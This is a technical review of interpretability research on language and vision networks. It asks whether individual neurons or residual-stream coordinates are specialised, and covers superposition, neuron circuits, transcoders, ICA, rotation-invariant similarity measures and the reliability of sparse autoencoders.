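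For example, suppose that just before a ReLU, network A has the values x and y, and network B has x + y and x − y. The two are weakly aligned because each network's values are linear combinations of the other's. After the ReLU, A's outputs bend only where x = 0 or y = 0, while B's bend where x = −y or x = y. A linear map can't move these bends, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned if they use these neurons. For them to be weakly aligned, B's neurons would have to bend in the same places as A's, so each would have to be a multiple of x or y.

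The theorem also connects the number of matching axes to the difficulty of the task. If every network of the given architecture needs at least m used neurons in a layer to reach a given loss, and the layer has d neurons, then at least m/d of them must match. For example, if a task needs 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60 per cent must match. For networks without redundant neurons, Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at the output spreads backwards through the layers, except at special weight settings that together have zero volume. They leave open how closely real networks meet these conditions and whether training favours the exceptions.

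The argument fails for the residual stream because the same change of axes can be applied throughout it without changing the network's function. Two transformers can therefore be perfectly weakly aligned and have no matching residual coordinates. The theory predicts matches only inside the blocks, for MLP neurons and for whole attention heads. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found strong linear similarity between vision transformers but little evidence of shared native axes. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the test having compared residual coordinates instead of components inside the blocks.

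The small advantage found in language models is consistent with the theorem, which shows that residual coordinates need not match but doesn't rule out a match. The advantage still needs another explanation. De Varda and colleagues raise the Adam optimiser as one possibility. Another is that coordinates get their responses from MLP neurons. If a few neurons supply most of a coordinate's input, and those neurons recur across models, the coordinate may recur too.

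They tested neither explanation. The second is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a few neurons would dominate a native coordinate more than a random direction. Nothing would cause this if the optimiser and architecture treated all directions of the stream alike. Inheritance could therefore be one way in which Adam's bias towards the native axes affects the activations. Repeating the matching experiment on pairs of models trained with and without an axis-dependent optimiser would test this directly.

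The residual stream's lack of an elementwise nonlinearity may also explain why the native axes are so much further from the best rotation here than in vision networks. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language requires the same state to represent many kinds of information at once, so units have to respond to more things. But Khosla and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which usually apply an elementwise nonlinearity in each layer, so the difference could come from the type of layer instead of from language. Measuring the MLP hidden neurons of the same twelve language models in the same way would help separate the two explanations.

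### What a score for one coordinate can support

Residual coordinates are arbitrary in the sense that the model's function doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and most readable information isn't aligned with them. But a trained model's native coordinates differ statistically from random directions. The differences are small but recur across models and targets, and methods whose results don't change under rotation can't detect them.

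Researchers have linked single units in language models to sentiment, number agreement and particular programming languages. In the residual stream, a strong correlation with such a feature isn't enough to show that a unit is special, because the best of several hundred random axes may correlate with the feature almost as strongly.

Evidence about MLP neurons can't show whether single residual-stream coordinates carry meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But that output is a direction in the residual stream, and it can be spread over any number of coordinates.

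A direction can also be special without being a native axis. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda uses the unembedding vector of the model's predicted token as a reference direction. This vector rotates with the stream, so measurements relative to it don't depend on the native coordinates. Guda found that the vector lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation and considers this striking, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within one degree of a right angle, so being nearly perpendicular is not unusual on its own.

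Any test of a single native coordinate has to account for how the researcher chose it. Suppose the best of 768 coordinates has a correlation of 0.45 with a feature on held-out text. The researcher should compare it with the best axis in each of many random rotations, chosen and tested in the same way. If those axes reach 0.46, the coordinate is no better than chance. If none of 99 rotations exceeds 0.43, the coordinate is probably closer to the feature than any axis would be in a randomly oriented basis. Even then, if a linear probe reaches 0.80, most of what the model represents about the feature lies outside that coordinate.

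Experiments that set a coordinate to zero also need a random direction as a control, because removing a random direction may change the model's predictions too. The random direction should carry a similar amount of activity, since an outlier coordinate can have a large effect just because its values are large.

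## What do neuron scores show inside the MLP layers of language models?

The nonlinearity in an MLP's hidden layer fixes the axes, so a low specialisation score there reflects how the network uses its neurons, not an unlucky choice of coordinates. Studies of language models show that many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, but that a few hundred neurons can control a particular behaviour.

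### How two neurons represent three features

"Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, describes superposition as counteracting the nonlinearity's tendency to align features with single neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a network that tolerates some overlap can represent far more than n features.

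Their best network with ten features and five neurons stored three of the features in two neurons when each feature was present in roughly 20 to 50 per cent of inputs. With all strengths simplified to 1, feature A raises both neurons, B raises the first and lowers the second, and C lowers the first and raises the second. After the ReLU, the three features produce (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the next layer can tell them apart.

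The code fails when features coincide. B and C together give (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), as if neither were present. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, two or more coincide in a fraction 3p² − 2p³ of inputs. Giving A and B a neuron each and ignoring C fails in a fraction p of inputs. For p = 0.3, the error rates are 22 per cent with superposition and 30 per cent without it. For p = 0.01, they are 0.03 per cent and 1 per cent. The rates are equal at p = 0.5, which is about where the trained networks stopped giving every neuron a single feature. The match is partly luck, because this count treats all errors as equally serious.

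Superposition lowers specialisation scores in a predictable way. Suppose a neuron's value before the nonlinearity is the sum of several independent yes/no features of equal strength.

| Features in the sum | Inputs with each feature | Variance explained by one feature | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 98 |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 3.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 1 |

The fall from the first row to the third reflects a different code in an MLP's hidden layer, but in the residual stream a rotation alone could produce the same fall.

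Low kurtosis alone doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, since the neuron in the last row has only one common feature and the lowest kurtosis of all. A kurtosis near 3, which most GPT-2 neurons have, is also ambiguous. Neurons that add up many rare features would have it, but so would a neuron that follows one property with a Gaussian distribution.

A low variance explained is also ambiguous because the analyst's list may not include the right feature. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers may seem to mix two topics when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies word identity as a confound in measures of superposition. In the 12-layer models it tested, fewer than 1 per cent of MLP neurons in any layer counted as selective for one sense of a word.

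### An activation function that favours single neurons

If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, an activation function that penalises spread-out codes should make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested this with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x),

where softmax converts the vector into positive weights that add up to 1 and favour its largest coordinates. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A feature on one neuron therefore survives, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks.

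Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed this penalty, and the researchers used that version for their main experiment. They showed evaluators text snippets that strongly activated a neuron, without saying which model the neuron came from. Evaluators had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

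In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons judged interpretable rose from about 35 to 60 per cent between the two versions. With 240 neurons from each version, chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. That comparison used 60 neurons from each version, so the difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

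The LayerNorm complicates even the clear result. Softmax divides all of a token's activations by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any such common factor, so a model with the simpler function x·exp(x) would compute the same thing. But the evaluators looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where spread-out features still had artificially small values. The common factor varies between tokens, so it can change any score computed across inputs, though it doesn't change a token's participation ratio.

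Elhage and colleagues looked for the features this might hide. One researcher on the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to detect "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations were unrelated to these words. The sorting wasn't blinded, but it supports the team's suspicion that the model still used superposition, in activations too small for the evaluators to notice. They later added a warning that strong activations are a poor guide to whether a neuron has one meaning overall. The experiment is good evidence that architecture changes what a neuron's strongest activations look like, but much weaker evidence that it removes superposition.

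### A few hundred neurons control subject–verb agreement

A behaviour may depend on few neurons even if those neurons also do other things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They used four sentence templates, choosing the units on 300 pairs of singular and plural versions per template and testing them on 40 new pairs.

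They first estimate how much each unit contributes to the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect verb form. They then keep the top-scoring units and set all others to their average over the dataset. Let m be the resulting logit difference. The set's faithfulness is

(m with only the set intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact),

so it is 1 if the set restores the full preference for the correct form. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages out the set and leaves everything else intact. It should be close to 0, because otherwise units outside the set can do the job without it.

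Sets of MLP hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP-output coordinates with similar scores. The first estimates came from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten steps between a unit's values in the two versions of a sentence. With this method, sets of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than sets of neurons.

Another estimate, RelP, closed the remaining gap and needs only one backward pass. It holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of each SiLU constant, so the gradient passes through a simpler model, but the final test used the original model. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to the autoencoder features. The model has 458,752 hidden neurons. The count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it appears at two word positions, so the number of distinct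 neurons may be lower. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters showed the same hundredfold gap between hidden neurons and outputs.

### Why MLP outputs made neurons look worse

Earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. But the MLP output is in the residual stream's space, and each hidden neuron adds a vector that can point in any direction in that space.

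Suppose a single hidden neuron controls a behaviour and its output vector points in a random direction in the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector's 500 or so largest coordinates account for half of its squared length, and about 1,800 account for 90 per cent. If those coordinates are counted as neurons, a behaviour that depends on one neuron seems to need hundreds or thousands. The earlier comparisons set learned features against these coordinates, which the architecture doesn't privilege, and left out the hidden neurons, which have fixed axes.

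Arora and colleagues also directly compared the estimated contributions of hidden neurons and output coordinates. The hidden neurons' contributions varied more in size and had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total effect. Important hidden neurons were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while important output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

They hypothesise, plausibly, that the privileged basis explains the hundredfold gap. But a hidden layer also has more coordinates than its output (14,336 versus 4,096), which could also contribute. A rotation control on the hidden activations would separate these effects. If the axes are responsible, the behaviour should need many more rotated axes than neurons.

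### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

If neurons are useful units, methods that search freely for better units might rediscover the neurons. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Each of its features has one direction for reading from the residual stream and one for writing to it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the original layers.

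The comparison needs one reading direction per neuron, but a gated neuron has two reading vectors, g for its gate and u for its linear branch. When the gate is wide open, the activation is approximately

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²].

Large positive activations therefore select inputs along g + u, and large negative ones select inputs along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.02.

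Rescaling u changes the direction of g + u, so the test isn't strictly well defined. But if g and u are perpendicular and one is twice as long as the other, giving them equal lengths turns their sum by only 18 degrees.

In late layers of the Gemma transcoders, neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter one. They were active far more often than other features and accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 per cent of all feature activations, respectively. They were rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

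Further tests on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B suggest that neuron features capture more of the layer's actual computation than the others do:

- The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input, had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder and the MLP. Neuron features alone reached the same value, and the other features reached about 0.05.
- In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 94 per cent of neuron features had a close match in a second transcoder trained from another random seed. Only about 9 per cent of the other features did.
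- In one type of transcoder, the reading directions of the other features stayed close to their random starting points, with a median cosine of 0.48. Those of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to theirs.

Features that barely move from random starting points will differ between seeds whether or not the MLP has more structure to find, so differences between seeds are weaker evidence on that question. The starting point also affects the count of neuron-like features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the reading directions at neurons, the share that ended with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. The public transcoders weren't started this way, so their neuron features are still good evidence that training finds neurons without starting from them, but the exact share depends partly on the starting point.

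Neuron features also don't show that neurons have single meanings. In an automated test of whether a unit's activating texts belong together, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations but noticeably worse across the full range of activations.

A neuron can score highly for a bigram (a specific pair of adjacent words) even if the text that activates it most doesn't contain that bigram. For each of 1,500 bigrams, the researchers chose the neuron that best separated texts with the bigram from texts without it. The average AUC was 0.988, meaning that a text with the bigram activated the neuron more than a text without it in 98.8 per cent of comparisons. Yet almost none of the chosen neurons had their bigram in the text that activated them most, compared with 75.6 per cent of transcoder features.

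The two results are compatible because bigrams are rare. If a bigram occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and 1.2 per cent of the other tokens activate the neuron more strongly, about 1,200 tokens outrank the bigram. The neuron helps to detect the bigram but isn't specialised for it.

### Neuron groups that recur across ordinary text

Researchers chose subject–verb agreement as a task in advance, but in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without specifying any behaviour. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by its gradient, and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual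 frequencies, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups.

Next they tested the groups on held-out prompts. A group of up to 128 neurons explains a set of layers for a given prompt if it meets three conditions:

- Setting the group to zero in those layers changes the prediction substantially.
- Keeping the group and setting the layers' other MLP neurons to zero changes it little.
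- Setting the group to zero along with the others changes it substantially.

The second and third tests also leave intact 17 neurons across the whole model that are influential on more than a fifth of prompts.

At least one group of neurons explained one or more layers for 10.3 per cent of prompts. Requiring at least four layers lowered this to 8.7 per cent, and requiring twelve lowered it to 3.3 per cent. In a smaller version of the experiment, the groups covered 9.9 per cent of prompts, and 2.9 per cent after the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. The groups therefore did clearly better than chance, but about a third of their coverage might have come from testing many groups on many prompts.

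The remaining 90 per cent of prompts don't all depend on large numbers of neurons. A prompt cannot count towards the other 10 per cent if removing the MLP computation in the tested layers hardly affects its prediction. The search may also have missed some groups of neurons, and it covered only the last token of each prompt and left out the last two layers, where influence was less concentrated.

One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 if they are identical. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that are always influential, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons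 in those layers gave a median of only 0.053.

The six neurons can largely replace one another. On 100 prompts where the group passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues removed each of the six in turn while keeping the neurons outside the group in those layers off. The average divergence was between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. With all six removed, it was 4.56. Someone who silenced one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

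### Causal neurons can have several meanings

None of these experiments measures how selective the causal neurons are across all text. Arora and colleagues set each unit outside their circuit to its average value over the same kinds of sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common. Their roughly 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural verbs, but not for everything the model needs to process the sentence.

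Testing a neuron on a narrow set of sentences can also hide its other meanings. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on plural subjects, dates and French text, each making up 1 per cent of tokens, and 0 on everything else. If the test sentences contain no dates or French, plurality explains all of the neuron's variance, but across ordinary text it explains only about a third. Removing the neuron would affect verb agreement whichever text was used to calculate the score.

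The neurons in the agreement circuit suggest that such cases are real. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task well, but another has positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Similarly, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 rather than a dedicated one. The transcoder has cleaner "red" features that each mix two to four neurons, so a combination of neurons can be specific even when the individual neurons aren't.

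A study that compares networks by their average specialisation score could miss differences in how many neurons a behaviour uses. Two layers could have equally low averages even if one uses six neurons for a behaviour and the other uses thousands. To tell them apart, researchers have to count how many neurons each behaviour needs, then measure those neurons' selectivity on text that wasn't chosen for the task.

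## What can be measured without relying on neurons?

Some measures give a layer and every rotated copy of it the same value. Other methods search the activations for the axes that score highest, or learn a new set of directions that can far outnumber the neurons. The first kind is the easiest to compute, but it can't show whether anything lies along the neuron axes.

### Measures that a rotation cannot change

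Let X be a matrix of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's mean. Its covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/N, where N is the number of inputs. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of C are the variances along the principal components. The effective dimension is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

This is the participation ratio formula, with variances in place of one vector's squared coordinates. It equals k if the activity spreads evenly over k perpendicular directions. Effective rank is a similar measure that turns the eigenvalues into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and computes exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ). Rotating the axes replaces X with XQ and C with QᵀCQ, which has the same eigenvalues, so neither measure changes.

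Other measures compare two layers, X and Y, on the same inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each layer and correlates the two lists. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, or the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If we replace X with XQ, the numerator becomes ‖YᵀXQ‖², which is the same number because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every row. In the denominator, ‖QᵀXᵀXQ‖ equals ‖XᵀX‖ for the same reason. More generally, Q cancels in any measure that uses X only through the dot products between inputs, because

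(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

One popular version of RSA is an exception. It defines the distance between two inputs as 1 minus the correlation of their activation vectors, and computing that correlation involves subtracting each vector's mean over neurons. Like LayerNorm, this subtraction singles out the all-ones direction, so only rotations that preserve that direction leave the result exactly the same.

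Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, point out that rotation-invariant measures can't capture similarities in the tuning of single neurons. In the idealised modular-addition layer with five equally strong frequencies, each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine, so the effective dimension is 10. After a random rotation, every neuron mixes all five frequencies, but the effective dimension is still 10 and the CKA between the original and rotated layers is exactly 1. Finding equal effective dimensions in two networks therefore doesn't show which of them has more specialised neurons.

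Ignoring rotations is appropriate for the residual stream, where they don't change what the network computes, but not for every layer. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating a rotated copy as equivalent would discard the meaning of those axes.

Rescaling one neuron in the hidden layer of a ReLU or gated MLP changes these measures, as it does the participation ratio, even though the network still computes the same function. Standardising the neurons first prevents this. Standardising isn't enough for the value vectors of an attention head, because any invertible map can be applied to them without changing the function. For those vectors, plain rank is the only one of these dimension measures that is well defined.

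Rotation invariance doesn't protect against outliers either. A single coordinate with a very large variance lowers the effective dimension in every basis.

### Why some data reveal their own axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the activations are linear mixtures of statistically independent sources and tries to recover those sources. It first whitens the data, transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Every rotation of whitened data is still white, so determining the final rotation requires a statistic other than variances and correlations, such as kurtosis, which is often sufficient.

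Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources with mean 0, variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis k, so that the average of each source's fourth power is 3 + k. An axis at an angle t to the first source reads

y = cos(t) s₁ + sin(t) s₂.

The variance of y is cos²t + sin²t = 1 at every angle. In the expansion of y⁴, the terms with odd powers average to zero because the sources are independent and have mean 0. The rest gives

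average of y⁴ = (3 + k)(cos⁴t + sin⁴t) + 6 cos²t sin²t.

Since 3cos⁴t + 6cos²t sin²t + 3sin⁴t = 3(cos²t + sin²t)² = 3, the excess kurtosis of y is

k(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

The excess kurtosis along an axis is k when the axis lies along a source, 0.625k at 30 degrees and k/2 at 45 degrees. An analyst who knows nothing about the sources can therefore look for them by turning the axes until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. If k is negative, as for a yes/no feature present in half of the inputs, the analyst looks for the lowest value instead of the highest.

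If the sources are Gaussian, k is 0 and so is the excess kurtosis at every angle. Other statistics can't identify them either, because rotation leaves the distribution of such sources unchanged. By Maxwell's theorem, no other independent variables have this property. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, state more generally that the data determine the sources, up to their order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

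They also give the formula for many sources. After whitening, the excess kurtosis along a unit vector v is Σ kⱼ cos⁴θⱼ, where kⱼ is the excess kurtosis of source j and θⱼ is the angle between v and that source's direction. For a random direction among 768 sources with an excess kurtosis of 100 each, this averages 100 × 3/770 = 0.39. A layer can therefore contain hundreds of very selective directions while nearly every neuron looks Gaussian.

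Varimax, an older method based on the same idea, keeps the leading principal components and rotates them to make their squared entries as unequal as possible. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) notes that this maximises the sum of the components' kurtosis. Psychologists have used varimax since the 1950s, for example to separate verbal from mathematical ability in exam results. Statisticians objected that all rotations fit the data equally well, so the chosen one couldn't mean anything.

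Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the objection holds only for Gaussian factors. They prove that varimax recovers independent factors with a kurtosis above 3, and that any factor that is zero on more than five-sixths of inputs meets this condition. Rare features, which favour superposition, are therefore also the easiest to locate by kurtosis.

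### Axes that recur across languages and models

If ICA finds real structure, separate datasets should give similar axes. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA separately to word embeddings in seven languages, each trained on its own text, and used translations to match the resulting axes. Axes for first names, ships, country names, plants and meals appeared in every language, while principal components matched less well. Nothing makes the stored coordinates agree across languages, so the agreement must come from how the words are arranged in the embedding space.

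Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Large activation vectors made the standard algorithm unstable. With a million activations from GPT-2, it converged in only two of twelve layers. Scaling every vector to the same length, and accepting a fit when 95 per cent of the components had settled, raised the number of layers that converged to ten.

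The ICA directions were more non-Gaussian than random directions or those of public sparse autoencoders, but this comparison favours ICA because ICA maximises non-Gaussianity. ICA was also competitive at sparse probing, a more informative test in which a classifier has to recognise a concept from a few components.

These results are about directions, so a researcher still has to compare the neurons with the directions ICA found to learn whether the neurons are specialised.

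### Overfitting and crowded layers

A search over all directions can find high kurtosis in pure noise. Suppose 100,000 activation vectors are Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. If an axis points at one of these vectors, that vector has a value of about √768 ≈ 28 along it, while the others typically have values around 1. That one vector adds about 768²/100,000 ≈ 5.9 to the kurtosis.

The false excess is roughly d²/N for d dimensions and N inputs. Auddy and Yuan prove that when N is far below d², the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is nearly perpendicular to every true source. *ICA based on the data asymmetry* (2017) describes the same failure in practice, where ICA isolates one or a few extreme samples. When Rohe and Zeng analysed 300,000 newspaper articles, they dropped 12 of the 50 leading components because each was concentrated on relatively few articles.

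d² is about 590,000 for GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and 5.3 million for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304. Liu and Han used a million activations, which is between the two. The theorem doesn't apply directly to their method, because its objective grows only linearly for large values, so a single extreme input has less influence. A simple check is to measure the kurtosis again on new inputs. If a direction was fitted to noise, its kurtosis will fall back to about 3.

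Recovering sources that are nearly Gaussian takes more data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han, 2022) gives a sufficient sample size for varimax. When the sources' excess kurtosis is small, halving it roughly quadruples that sample size.

Superposition is a harder problem, since ICA returns at most as many components as the layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues' small network stored three features in two neurons, and ICA could return only two axes for them. Some versions of ICA allow more components, but Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2016), in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*, show that several of them have optimal solutions in which learned directions duplicate one another. ICA also assumes that the components are independent, which is only approximately true. *Understanding Higher-Order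 Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the dependence that remains between the components ICA finds in word embeddings.

### Learning more directions than neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed for layers with more features than dimensions. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, whose entries are called latents:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

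The decoder reconstructs the activation vector as a sum of learned directions, one for each active latent:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most latents at zero. The original design uses a ReLU for σ and adds a penalty λΣ|zᵢ|. TopK autoencoders instead keep the k largest latents and set the others to zero. Transcoders have the same structure, but their latents describe an MLP layer's computation rather than a single set of activations.

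This objective does not depend on the network's native axes. If we rotate x by Q, we can keep every latent and error the same by replacing W_enc with W_enc Qᵀ and W_dec with Q W_dec, and rotating the decoder's bias by the same Q. The training path may still depend on the axes if we train the autoencoder with Adam.

Researchers then score each latent much as they would a neuron. In automated interpretation, one language model describes the texts that activate a latent most, and another uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. Token entropy measures how many different tokens activate the latent. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can identify a concept such as sentiment.

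Some scores mostly reflect the training settings. A TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time, has an average activation rate of 64/16,384, or about 0.4 per cent, whatever network it is trained on. A latent that is active at this rate, and equally strong each time, has a kurtosis of about 250. Most GPT-2 neurons have a kurtosis near 3, but this difference doesn't show that the autoencoder has uncovered specialisation in the network, because the latents of any TopK autoencoder with these settings would be active this rarely on average.

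A latent that is often active isn't necessarily an error. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. When they removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, almost no dense latents appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse latents didn't have this effect. Some dense latents tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token.

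### Larger dictionaries make narrower latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* how training can combine simple features instead of separating them. In their example, inputs combine three colours with three shapes, all equally often. An autoencoder with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, it can use one for each combination, with only one active at a time, and the sparsity penalty favours this solution. A "square" latent is active on a third of inputs and has a kurtosis of 1.5, while a "blue square" latent is active on a ninth and has a kurtosis of 7.1. The score is almost five times higher even though the network is the same.

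They tested for this in GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. When they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, those without a close match usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Other latents from the larger dictionary were finer versions or combinations of latents already in the smaller one. A second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of the first, split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

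Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size to suit the task. But part of the dictionary seems stable across sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 73 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary tested.

A related problem is absorption. A latent for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent already covers that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that none of the public Gemma autoencoders it tested identified first letters as well as a linear probe. A latent can therefore look specific in its strongest examples but miss many of the inputs it seems to represent.

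### Different seeds find different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other autoencoder. Autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of them, and autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared about 30 per cent. Many latents without a counterpart still had good explanations, so a second run may not find the same feature even if it is interpretable.

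Smaller dictionaries are more reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), 93 per cent of latents matched in a dictionary of 15. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports 92 per cent for a dictionary of 512 latents and 55 per cent for one of 32,768.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply to Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, which is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments partly because the dictionary was smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and a tenth in at most 5 per cent.

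Removing the unstable latents had much less effect than removing the stable ones. It barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. More training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8 per cent were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents are alternative sets of axes for the same part of activation space. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the directions of unstable latents from one run approximated well the space that unstable latents occupied in another.

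That space's effective rank was about 60 per cent of the stream's width, and even a random subspace that large would capture 60 per cent of any vector's squared length on average. The artificial experiment therefore shows that the explanation can work, but not how much of the instability in real models it accounts for, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge.

Conclusions about a whole layer may be more reliable than conclusions about single latents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) repeated its measurements of a model's overall activation structure with three autoencoders trained from different random seeds and got nearly identical results.

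### Autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The latents often got explanation scores similar to those from the trained models, especially for larger models. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. When they instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the explanation scores fell almost to chance.

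The last result suggests why the random models did so well. A random transformer still gives the same token similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent specific to that token, and an explanation like "the word 'lion'" is easy to verify. Token entropy, which is higher when a latent responds to more varied tokens, supports this. It rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines and better measures of how abstract a latent is, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

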